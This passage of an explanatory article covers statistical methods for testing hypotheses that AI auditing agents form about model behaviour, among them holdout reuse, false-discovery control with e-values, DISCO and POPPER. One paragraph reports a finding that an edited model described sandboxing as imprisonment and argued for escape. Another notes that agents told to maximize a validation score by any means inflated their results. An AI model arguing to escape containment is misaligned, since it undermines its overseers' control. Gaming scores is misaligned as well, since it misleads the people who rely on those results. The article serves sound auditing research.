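| | Sentences to complete | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | Common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Ten edited facts | Personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | Sentences to complete | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | Common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | Personality and values | 135 | 0 | – | – |
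| | Sentences to complete | 50 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | Common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The edited model is the best example of why this kind of testing is useful. The edits changed its results on a standard personality test, which measures how likely a model is to agree with a statement, by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, but they changed its written answers much more. The edited model often treated personal statements as items in a psychological assessment. It also had a habit of bringing up Albania, probably because one of the ten edits said that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the Albanian capital, when he died.

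The zero for the third model is reassuring, because a pipeline prone to false alarms would probably have produced some there. But nobody knows for certain that this model's personality was unchanged. An auditor could measure false alarms more cleanly by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, since any hypothesis that passed would have to be false.

The counts also depend on the checker. For the edited model, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per prompt bank passed with Qwen3-Next as the checker, but only 14.0 passed with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. For the reasoning-trained model, the range was narrower, from 44.7 to 53.3. All three checkers ranked the alterations in the same order, so the ranking is fairly reliable, but a weak hypothesis may pass with one checker and fail with another.

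### How a validation set wears out

Each time the company rewords a hypothesis in light of the validation answers, those answers become a less fair test. Suppose staff read the 117 failures that didn't involve a deadline and notice that four mention a birthday. Only 20 of the validation questions mention one, so the failure rate for birthdays is 20%. The bot normally fails on about one in 20 such questions, so the high rate is due to chance, but the staff don't know that and widen the hypothesis to "a deadline or a birthday". They then do the same with four more clusters of the same size that also arose by chance. The AUC on the validation set rises from 0.61 to 0.65, but on new questions it would be about 0.60, slightly lower than before the changes.

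*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be when the data contain no pattern at all. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 withheld examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They selected features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the withheld examples. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new examples. Each selected feature happened to correlate slightly with the label in the withheld examples, and combining 500 of them added these chance correlations together.

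Their remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the withheld data. The program compares each result on the training data with the same result on the withheld data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they aren't, the analyst gets the withheld-data result with random noise added, which reveals little about individual examples. Each result that fails to hold up uses some of a fixed budget, and the protection ends when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that unrestricted exploration generates many bad hypotheses, which would soon use up the budget. The objection applies strongly to a language model that can write hundreds of hypotheses an hour.

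In practice, reuse often does much less harm than the random-feature experiment suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. The agents checked their models against a validation set, sometimes hundreds of times, but saw only the scores. The models did about as well on data the agents had never used as on the validation set. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the true result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

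Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because good strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for the accidents of a particular dataset. The same should be true of a one-sentence hypothesis. If the company chooses among *K* sentences that it listed in advance, a standard formula guarantees with 95% probability that the measured accuracy of every one of them is within

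√(ln(2*K* / 0.05) / (2*n*))

of its true accuracy on *n* questions. For 3,000 questions, the margin is 2.5 percentage points for one sentence and 4.2 points for 1,000. Choosing among a thousand sentences doesn't even double the margin. However, 4.2 points is a lot when the bot fails only 6% of the time, and a sentence that keeps growing by "or a birthday" soon leaves any list that the company could have made in advance.

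The company should therefore limit what its proposer learns. Agents in the same study did at least as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, so the company can tell its proposer only whether each sentence it submits is better than the previous best. Once the proposer or the staff have read the actual validation failures, the company should treat that set as part of the discovery data.

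### What the lock-box set adds

Even if the company is careful, it will usually have tried several wordings, checkers and cut-offs on the validation set before settling on one of each. The lock-box set gives it one test that those choices could not have influenced. *Predicting recovery following stroke* points out that this test stays fair only if no decision depends on its result.

Before the company opens the 2,000 lock-box questions to test the deadline hypothesis, it should write down the exact sentence, the checker and its instructions, the test, and the smallest gap it would care about. If the validation result was right, about 300 of the questions will mention a deadline, with about 42 failures, and the other 1,700 will have about 78 failures. The gap would again be about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 4. A gap of 2 points would count against the hypothesis, and the company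 couldn't reword the sentence and try again on the same questions.

A small lock-box set can make a result look more certain than it is. In *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, researchers set aside videos of 186 infants and opened them only after publicly registering every feature and processing step. The AUC on these videos was 0.77, close to the AUC during development. But only 19 of the infants were positive cases, so the margin of error is about ±0.13 by a standard approximation. A method with a true AUC of 0.68 could easily have produced the same result.

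Auditors of a language model can replace a used-up lock-box set more easily than medical researchers or economists can, because they can query the model again. Madras and colleagues make new queries part of the test, having found that 40% to 95% of the discoveries reported by simpler methods were false. These queries should use new prompts. If auditors have fitted a hypothesis to the validation questions, the model will tend to fail on the same ones again, which makes the hypothesis look better than it is.

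### Other kinds of prompt

The company split its questions at random, so the lock-box questions come from the same customers, products and months as the discovery questions. Testing on the lock-box questions can't show whether deadlines also cause trouble in another country or after the company adds phone support. The cerebral palsy researchers likewise claim only that their method should work on data collected under similar conditions.

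Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on contexts other than the one that produced it. The results differ widely between hypotheses. The hypothesis about step-by-step reasoning and ethical limits had an AUC of 0.92 in its own context and 0.95 in others, so it describes a general change in how the model writes. For the hypothesis that the edited model recast entertainers as political figures, the AUC fell from 0.88 in its own context to 0.56 in others.

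Another hypothesis, which would alarm many auditors, was that the edited model was more likely than the base model to describe sandboxing (confining an AI system for safety) as imprisonment and argue for escape. The base model discussed it as a technical measure. The hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58 in its own context and 0.49, no better than guessing, elsewhere. But most of the other prompts had nothing to do with sandboxing and couldn't have elicited the behavior, so the low figure doesn't refute the hypothesis. The auditor should add "when asked about sandboxing" to the hypothesis and not present the finding as a general change in the model's character.

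Even these tests are fairly undemanding, because the other contexts come from the same prompt bank and have the same format. Changing the prompt bank can affect the results more, as it did for the model trained to unlearn Harry Potter.

AUC can also mislead when the mix of questions changes. Suppose that before the holidays, the share of customers who mention a deadline rises from 15% to 40%, while the bot's failure rates stay at 14% for questions with a deadline and 4.6% for the rest. The AUC of the deadline rule rises from 0.61 to 0.65, although the bot behaves as before. The company should look at the two failure rates as well as the AUC when it compares countries, seasons or products.

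These comparisons need a lot of data. With only 30 billing questions that mention a deadline, the bot would typically fail on about four if the pattern holds for billing and on one or two if it doesn't. Luck could easily hide that difference, so the company should collect several hundred more such questions before it decides that the pattern doesn't apply to billing.

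## Testing many hypotheses without reporting false ones

A proposer can write hundreds of hypotheses like the deadline one. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses, about 31% of those in the final report were false and had passed by chance, and this share grows as true hypotheses become rarer. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who checks 10,000 concepts for a difference between two groups of texts, when only 100 of them really differ. Even if all 100 pass a significance cut-off of 0.05, 83% of the 595 concepts that pass don't really differ between the groups.

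One remedy is to divide the cut-off by the number of hypotheses, which makes even a single false hypothesis unlikely to pass. For 10,000 concepts the cut-off would be 0.000005, and many real differences would fail to meet it. An auditor who plans to follow up each finding can usually tolerate a few false findings, as long as they make up a small share of the list.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

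The standard way to limit that share is a procedure that the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. Suppose the company has *K* hypotheses and will tolerate a false discovery rate of *α*. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ *k* × *α* / *K*

It then accepts the hypotheses ranked 1 to *k*. (To accept a hypothesis here means to reject its null.)

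When *K* hypotheses are tested with a cut-off of *t*, at most about *K* × *t* false ones pass by chance. If *k* hypotheses pass in total, the false share is roughly *Kt*/*k*, and the procedure picks the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below *α*. With 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true, a target of 10% would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.011. If the true ones still passed, the report would contain about 11 hypotheses, one of them false.

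That means 9% of the reported hypotheses are false, slightly below the 10% target. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, explains that the procedure holds the rate to *α* times the proportion of tested hypotheses that are false, which is 90% here. If half the hypotheses were true, a 10% target would hold the rate to 5%. Goeman's improved version, closed BH, finds more true hypotheses, especially when many of those tested are true.

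Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent p-values. It also holds for a kind of positive dependence, roughly where a low p-value for one hypothesis makes low p-values for others more likely. A company that tests all its hypotheses on the same answers can't count on either condition. "The customer asks for money back" and "the customer wants to return a gift" apply to many of the same questions, so their p-values may not be independent. "The question is long" and "the question is short" never apply to the same question, so a low p-value for one may make a low p-value for the other less likely. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the guarantee holds under any dependence if *α* is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 2.9 for ten hypotheses.

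### Evidence as the return on a bet

Neither correction accounts for the company checking a p-value, collecting more answers if the result looks promising, and checking again. If the company tests a false hypothesis on up to five new batches of questions and stops as soon as one batch gives a p-value below 0.05, it will wrongly confirm the hypothesis 23% of the time. An agent that questions a model works in much the same way, so it needs a measure of evidence that accounts for repeated checks.

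An e-value is the amount of money a bettor would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the null is true. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 under the null. When the null is true, an e-value therefore reaches 20 at most one time in 20, because if it did so more often, its average would be above 1.

A company can turn a p-value into an e-value with the formula

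*E* = *κp*<sup>*κ*−1</sup>

where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1 that it chooses in advance. With *κ* = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of *p*. A p-value of 0.01 turns the dollar into $5, while an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 turns it into 71 cents. A smaller *κ* is a bolder bet. With *κ* = 0.2, the same two p-values return about $8 and 35 cents.

The company combines batches by multiplying their e-values, which is like betting all the winnings from each batch on the next. P-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 from three new batches become e-values of 3.5, 2.2 and 5, and their product is about 40. The company can stop after any batch, for any reason, and the product is still a valid e-value.

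The drawback is that the test is stricter when there is only one batch. For a single hypothesis and a 10% error rate, the e-value has to reach 10, which with *κ* = 0.5 requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 instead of 0.1. The refund result from the first small table had a p-value of 0.003, so it would narrowly fail. The deadline result would pass easily, because its p-value was below one in a trillion, which gives an e-value above 500,000.

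### Ten hypotheses, two procedures

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, eBH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

*k* × *E*<sub>[*k*]</sub> / *K* ≥ 1/*α*

and accepts the top *k* hypotheses. Suppose the company tests ten hypotheses with a target of 10% and *κ* = 0.5.

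| Rank | P-value | Highest p-value allowed (Benjamini-Hochberg) | E-value | E-value needed (eBH, 10 hypotheses) | E-value needed (eBH, room for 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 158 | 50 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 50 | 33 | 167 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 16 | 25 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.10 | below 1.6 | 17 to 10 | 83 to 50 |

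Benjamini-Hochberg accepts five hypotheses and eBH accepts three. If the company had allowed for 50 hypotheses before it started and then tested only these ten, eBH would accept one, whose e-value barely reaches the required 500.

The guarantee of eBH holds however the e-values depend on each other. If eBH accepts *k* hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least *K*/(*αk*). Each false hypothesis among them adds 1/*k* to the false share, and 1/*k* is at most *αE*/*K*, where *E* is that hypothesis's e-value. The e-value of a false hypothesis averages at most 1, and there are at most *K* false hypotheses, so the expected false share is at most *K* × *α*/*K* = *α*. The proof only adds averages, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the e-values are related.

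A better reason to use e-values than protection against dependence is that an agent can keep adding evidence to a hypothesis and decide as it goes when to stop. Protection against dependence alone doesn't justify converting p-values to e-values. In this example, Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction also allows any dependence, and it still accepts all five hypotheses. Wang and Ramdas say that eBH will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg if the e-values come from converted p-values.

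Statisticians are also making eBH less strict. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that eBH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which makes it miss true discoveries. In *Bringing closure to FDR control*, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) developed a closed version that usually accepts more hypotheses with the same guarantee, and would accept four of the ten here.

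### How often agents report patterns that don't exist

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how much all this matters when one AI model looks for patterns in another. They set five tasks:

- **Word count:** for which dishes does a model write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- **Hedging:** on which topics does it answer without words that express uncertainty?
- **Cats:** when does an image model favor a particular coat color, if the prompt doesn't mention one?
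- **Handedness:** for which activities does it draw mostly right-handed people?
- **Symmetry:** which patterns can it mirror accurately, and which does it get wrong?

Each search could send the target model between 400 and 900 prompts. Five kinds of agent reported patterns without any statistical test, and Madras and colleagues then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new prompts. The false discovery rates of 40% to 95% mentioned earlier come from these replications, and the rates on individual tasks varied even more. On the recipe task, an agent that wrote unusual prompts and adapted them to the answers had a false discovery rate of 83% when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

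The researchers next added eBH to the same agents to select which hypotheses to keep, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Each agent used half its prompts for the search and the other half to test its hypotheses. This lowered the false discovery rates to around 10%, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of prompts.

The table shows averages per search for the text and image tasks. A discovery counts as replicated if it reached a p-value of 0.05 or lower on the new prompts. The false discovery rates come from a different calculation on the same replications, so the two columns don't match exactly.

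| Method | Replicated, text | False discovery rate, text | Replicated, images | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the target model to describe itself | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Spread prompts evenly over fixed categories | 1.3 | 70% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Repeat prompts in fewer categories | 2.2 | 63% | 2.6 | 59% |
| Adaptive unusual prompts | 3.1 | 45% | 3.7 | 51% |
| Investigator that keeps a research log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
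| Investigator with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Test in rounds, with room reserved in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Accept any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

Some agents exceeded the 10% target even with eBH. On the handedness task, 29% of the discoveries based on the model's description of itself were false. Madras and colleagues suspect that these agents' instructions didn't do enough to rule out hypotheses that nobody could properly test. eBH can't correct for a hypothesis whose meaning changes between the first test and the replication.

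### How DISCO avoids reserving room

The proof of eBH works only if *K* doesn't depend on the results. If an agent stops writing new hypotheses as soon as a false one gets a large e-value by chance, *K* will be small exactly when that e-value is large, and the expected false share can exceed *α*. The usual solution is to fix *K* in advance at the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test, which is 30 if it has 900 prompts in batches of 30. If the agent then spends three batches on each of ten hypotheses, each hypothesis needs an e-value three times as large as it would if *K* were 10.

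DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. It works in rounds.

1. The agent picks a hypothesis it has already tested or writes a new one.
2. It sends the target model a batch of new prompts that fit the hypothesis.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value, and the program multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
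4. If the e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments), or the hypothesis has had three rounds, the agent can't test it again. The agent also abandons a hypothesis whose e-value falls below 0.99.
5. When the prompts run out, the program runs eBH with *K* set to the number of hypotheses tested, at a level adjusted to keep the guarantee.

In the basic version, the part of the agent that picks hypotheses never sees the target model's answers or the exact e-values, only which of a few broad ranges each e-value falls in. Once we know the ranges that a false hypothesis's e-value passed through, its exact value gives no further information about how many other hypotheses the agent went on to test. This means the step in the proof that would otherwise fail when *K* varies still holds. A false hypothesis could still get an extremely large e-value, but this should be rare, and the ceiling guards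 against it.

Before a search begins, the guarantee is

false discovery rate ≤ *α* × *E*<sub>A</sub> + *K*<sub>max</sub> × *P*<sub>H</sub>

Here *P*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, *E*<sub>A</sub> is the highest average e-value of false hypotheses that stay below it, and *K*<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. The result depends heavily on the settings. With a 5% target, at most 30 hypotheses, three rounds each, a ceiling of 200 and *κ* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and *κ* = 0.2, it gives about 12%, so the program would have to run eBH at a stricter level to meet the target.

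In their experiments, Madras and colleagues used a second guarantee, which they calculated after each search from what happened during it. This guarantee is usually tighter, but it applies only if no false hypothesis reached the ceiling. The chance that one did was at most about 4% on average for the text tasks and 2% for the image tasks.

The mathematics relies on four assumptions. The first two are that the method limits retesting and restricts the view of the results. The third is that the p-values of false hypotheses follow a known distribution, which the researchers can ensure by adding a little randomness to the test. The fourth is that the target model's answer to a prompt doesn't depend on earlier prompts and answers. This is true of a fixed model that starts each conversation afresh, but it may not hold for a support bot that remembers customers or that the company updates during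 the audit.

### What the experiment leaves open

DISCO made about 60% more true discoveries than the otherwise similar method that reserved room in advance. Hiding the exact e-values from the agent seems to have done no harm. On the text tasks, the version that showed the agent only ranges found 8.9 true patterns per search, compared with 5.3 for a version that showed it exact e-values and so had a weaker guarantee.

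The guarantee may be needed only when true patterns are scarce. The last row of the table shows a simple rule that accepts any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, however many the agent has tested. The rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, yet only about 1% of the patterns it reported were false. It found slightly more true patterns than DISCO on the text tasks and somewhat fewer on the image tasks. But in simulations where true patterns were scarce, the rule's false discovery rate exceeded the target, while DISCO's didn't. A company searching a well-behaved model for rare faults is probably in a situation closer to those simulations.

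DISCO also did poorly on symmetry, finding only one true pattern per search. The investigator without eBH found about two, along with many false ones. Madras and colleagues suggest that models are poor at guessing which patterns an image model can mirror, so even a good test had few true hypotheses to confirm.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviors, so all these false discovery rates are estimates. They use Storey's method, which relies on false hypotheses producing p-values above 0.5 about half the time, while true ones with sizeable effects rarely do. If 3 out of 10 discoveries have p-values above 0.5 on the new prompts, the estimate is 6 false discoveries. A simpler method counts every discovery that fails to reach 0.05 as false, but this includes effects that are real and small. The two estimates mostly agreed on average.

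The replications weren't fully independent of the searches, because the same discovery model wrote the new prompts and set up the automatic graders. A grader's systematic errors can therefore make a false pattern replicate, as with the judge whose handbook lacked a page. Madras and colleagues also warn that a hypothesis may hold only for the way its prompts were written. They asked the agents to state in each hypothesis how to test it, and dropped the vague ones, but they leave testing the patterns in a different set-up to later work. This is another reason for the support-bot company to replicate its agent's findings on real customers' questions, and it should use graders the agent didn't build.

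The guarantee also doesn't cover a hypothesis that the agent rewords partway through testing. The company should count the new wording as a new hypothesis and restart its bet at $1.

### Testing one broad claim in several ways

DISCO tests the same sentence repeatedly, whereas *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests several consequences of one broad claim. Its system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One agent designs a test, and another writes and runs the code for it. POPPER multiplies the resulting e-values until the product reaches a threshold or the tests run out.

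One claim was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. With *κ* = 0.5 and a 10% error rate, the product had to reach 10. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which halved the product to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes across tissues, with a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth looked at rare variants of the gene and gave a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the product to 30.78. This final value fits the formula only if the third test also halved the product.

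This works only if every consequence must be false when the broad claim is false. Suppose the company's claim is that time pressure makes its bot invent policies. "The bot invents more policies when the customer mentions a deadline" is a reasonable test. "Customers who mention a deadline write longer messages" could be true even if time pressure had no effect, so confirming it wouldn't support the claim. POPPER uses a language model to screen out such irrelevant tests. Without the screening, its false positive rate on one set of biology claims rose from 8% to 34%. The screening was a little more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of proposed tests as strongly implied by the claim, compared with their 77%.

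On three sets of claims, POPPER with screening accepted between 8% and 10% of false claims and about 60% of true ones. Its error rates on one set were similar to those of nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and it worked almost ten times as fast. But when it ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest model tested, it accepted 78% of the false claims in that same set. Huang and colleagues found that misreading a p-value was the most common cause of POPPER's mistakes.

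POPPER limits the error rate for each claim separately, so if the company gave it 100 claims, 10 of them true, it would accept about 6 true claims and 7 false ones. Huang and colleagues mention controlling the false discovery rate as future work. Since POPPER's final product is an e-value, the company could run eBH on all 100 products, but a claim with a product of 30.78 would pass only if at least 32 others had products as large. POPPER would therefore have to keep testing well beyond the point where it now stops.

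### Testing every feature at once

Carlson's approach is for a fixed collection of texts. A sparse autoencoder trained by someone else marks each text for thousands of features, and the researcher tests all of them. Movva and colleagues first use the labels to choose about 20 features, but Carlson skips this step because it can discard real differences and gives researchers another choice to tinker with.

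To correct for so many tests, Carlson limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries. With *k* = 5 and a 5% limit, there is a 95% chance that the list contains no more than four false discoveries. The threshold comes from a simulation on the researcher's own data:

1. For each text, take the differences between its feature values and the averages for all texts.
2. Multiply all of a text's differences by one random number, then add up the results over all texts. This gives every feature a score that reflects only chance.
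3. Write down the fifth-largest score.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that the fifth-largest score exceeds only 5% of the time.

All the features of a text share one random number, so the simulated scores are related to each other in the same way as the real ones. The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume that the features are independent or allow for the worst possible dependence.

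Allowing up to four false discoveries can yield many more discoveries. In an experiment on how people explain inflation, with 758 responses and 5,420 features, Carlson made 162 discoveries this way, compared with 106 when the procedure had to make even one false discovery unlikely. The numbers were 17 and 3 in a second experiment, where some participants read news about inflation, and 15 and 5 in a third, about why people publicly oppose defunding the police. Four false discoveries would be about 2% of 162 but almost a quarter of 17, so it makes sense to choose *k* with the likely number of discoveries in mind.

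This kind of limit is also more informative about a single report than the false discovery rate, which is an average. A method with a rate of 10% could produce nine reports with no false hypotheses and a tenth in which every hypothesis is false. This is more likely when hypotheses overlap, because one unlucky set of answers can make them all pass. Carlson shows how to limit the chance that the false share of any one report exceeds a chosen level. In the inflation example, the researcher could add the next 13 features to the 162 and still have 95% confidence that no more than 10% of the list was false.

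These guarantees are approximate and improve with more data, and the theory requires *k* to be small without specifying how small. Carlson suggests finding out with a placebo test. For the support bot, the company would repeatedly shuffle the failure labels among the answers, so that no feature could truly predict failure, and rerun the whole procedure each time. If it made five or more discoveries in much more than 5% of these runs, the limit would have failed. This test takes little compute and works as well for the other procedures in this section.

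A weakness of the approach is that it names features only after testing them. Carlson checks each name by having a language model use it to predict whether the feature is active on held-out texts, and calls the name good if more than 75% of the predictions are correct. But accuracy is as misleading for rare features as it is for rare failures, so the company should also test the finished sentence on its validation set.

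Many discoveries may also repeat the same finding in different words. When Carlson compared 138 workplace emails written with and without access to ChatGPT, the method made 128 discoveries. Three of the largest were about the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". A language model that writes hypotheses will repeat itself too, which can make a false discovery rate look better than it is. Suppose the company's list contains 18 versions of the refund rule, which is true, and two unrelated false hypotheses. The false share is 10%, as promised, but only one of the three distinct ideas on the list is true. The company should merge hypotheses that apply to nearly the same questions before it tests them, without looking at which answers failed.

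## Checking whether a hypothesis is new

The deadline hypothesis held up on unseen questions, and its p-value is small enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction. It may still not be new, depending on whose knowledge counts. A published report on support bots may already describe the problem, or the company's support staff may have noticed it without writing it down. A language model might also have guessed it from a one-line description of the bot, in which case the company labelled 10,000 answers to find a hypothesis it could have got for a few cents. A hypothesis may be new relative to only some of these baselines, so each needs its own check.

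### Known weaknesses

The company can start by listing faults that people have already reported. Developers describe some in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Others appear in benchmarks, incident reports and the company's own complaints file.

The company should rewrite each known weakness on this list as a rule that the checker can apply to questions, then measure what the new hypothesis predicts beyond those rules, much as the economists controlled for known features of faces. Comparing the wording of the hypothesis with the list isn't enough, because a weakness like "Language models make things up" covers nearly every failure of a support bot but doesn't help anyone predict which questions will go wrong.

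Suppose the refund rule is the only known weakness that predicts anything here. The table splits the validation questions by both rules.

| Validation questions | Total | Invented policy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, mentions a deadline | 250 | 48 | 19.2% |
| Refund, no deadline | 750 | 72 | 9.6% |
| Other subject, mentions a deadline | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Other subject, no deadline | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |

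If only refunds mattered, the bot should have failed on about 36 of the 450 deadline questions (12% of 250 plus 3% of 200), but it failed on 63. Deadlines double the failure rate on refund questions and triple it on the others, so the deadline hypothesis explains failures that the refund hypothesis doesn't. Ranking questions by both rules gives an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for refunds alone. By Liang's completeness measure, the company can explain about 70% of what its predictor detects, up from 60%.

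No list of known faults is complete, so an audit should state which documents it searched when it calls a hypothesis new. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) had a language model write general laws about AI research and checked whether each was new. They compared each law only with the papers they had retrieved on its topic, about 70 on average, and called the result "qualified novelty".

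### Forecasts from people

Support staff and auditors know things that no document contains. After seeing a result, they may feel they knew it all along, so the company has to collect their forecasts first. It should include hypotheses that failed the test, or forecasters will work out that every hypothesis on the list is true. For each hypothesis, forecasters give the probability that the condition makes failures more common, less common or not meaningfully different in frequency.

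All three outcomes are necessary. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had language models propose claims about how changes to small neural networks affect accuracy, and asked a panel of other models how likely each claim was. They learned this after first making the mistake of asking only for the probability that an effect was higher under a given condition, and treating the remainder as the probability that it was lower.

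Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that deadlines make failures more common, a 10% chance that they make them less common and a 70% chance that they make no difference. A measure that subtracts 20 from 100 gives "less common" a probability of 80%, so a result the forecaster gave only a 10% chance would look obvious. In Yang and Shi's main data, no true claim of a decrease could count as surprising, although more than half of the true claims were of that kind. The faulty measure passed three rounds of tests, with criteria the researchers had set in advance, before an outside audit caught the error.

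Their corrected score for a set of claims is

*R* = Σ(*T* − *π*)

where *T* is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if not, and *π* is the panel's probability for it, adjusted for any general tendency to guess too high or too low. If forecasters expect 4 of the company's 10 hypotheses to hold and 7 do, *R* is 3. A high score may only mean that the forecasters knew little, so Yang and Shi recommend a panel at least as well informed as the proposer. The company should therefore ask people who answer customers every day, and it should ask more than a few, since 15 practitioners gave the economists only a rough estimate.

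### What a language model would guess

The easiest baseline is a language model that hasn't seen the data. The company tells it only that the target is a support bot for an online shop, that the bot works from a handbook and that it sometimes invents policies. The company then asks for the ten conditions most likely to make the bot do this. Because the lists will vary, the company repeats the request 20 times and counts how many lists contain each confirmed hypothesis. Refunds might appear in 19 lists, deadlines in 8 and gift cards in 1.

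The guessing experiment in *Would this change your answer?* covered the Russian answer and three other published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested a cause. The researchers described each behavior without giving the cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for five hypotheses, ten times per model for each case. Another model judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the cause the tool had suggested.

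| Behavior | Cause | Opus 4.1: first guess / top three | Opus 4.5: first guess / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Faulty training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong output and gives the right answer | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model has a rhyme in mind before it starts the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
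| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model had memorized the wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Both models' training data predates the paper about the tool, so the models can't have memorized these cases from it. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have accidentally included hints. The models also had a specific behavior to explain, whereas an auditor often doesn't know which behavior to look for. The researchers acknowledge this, but say that generating hypotheses is still valuable when someone has to scan many transcripts.

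They also expect that a leading model could guess roughly the right explanation for almost any unexpected behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. Even if that is true, most of those guesses would be wrong, and the company would need data to identify the right ones. It could compare the search of real answers with guessing by testing every guess on the validation set, with the usual correction for many hypotheses. The confirmed hypotheses found only by searching real answers would then be a fair measure of what the search added.

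A guess list can't reveal another kind of novelty, where a model thinks of an idea but expects it to be false. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, measure this by asking a model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, then asking *n* more times after showing it the results of an experiment. If it says yes *a* times before and *b* times after, its estimated belief moves from

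(1 + *a*) / (2 + *n*) to (1 + *a* + *b*) / (2 + 2*n*)

and the hypothesis counts as surprising if the belief crosses 0.5. With ten answers each time, 3 yeses before and 10 after would move the belief from 0.33 to 0.64, which counts. With 3 before and 6 after it would reach only 0.45.

The researchers used this measure to guide a search through scientific datasets, and had people with graduate degrees in technical subjects rate the resulting hypotheses. Of the hypotheses that counted as surprising by that measure, 67% also surprised the raters. When the search instead favored hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, the figure was 11%. The company should therefore measure how much the model's belief changes instead of asking it for a novelty rating.

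What counts as surprising also changes during an audit. Once the company knows about refunds, a finding about exchanges is less surprising. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts about hypotheses that *AutoDiscovery* had counted as surprising. For 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, the experts said that earlier findings from the same search were informative, so the results may not have been real surprises. The researchers then showed a model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief about each hypothesis, and the number of surprises in a search of 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53.

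### Whether the proposer used the data

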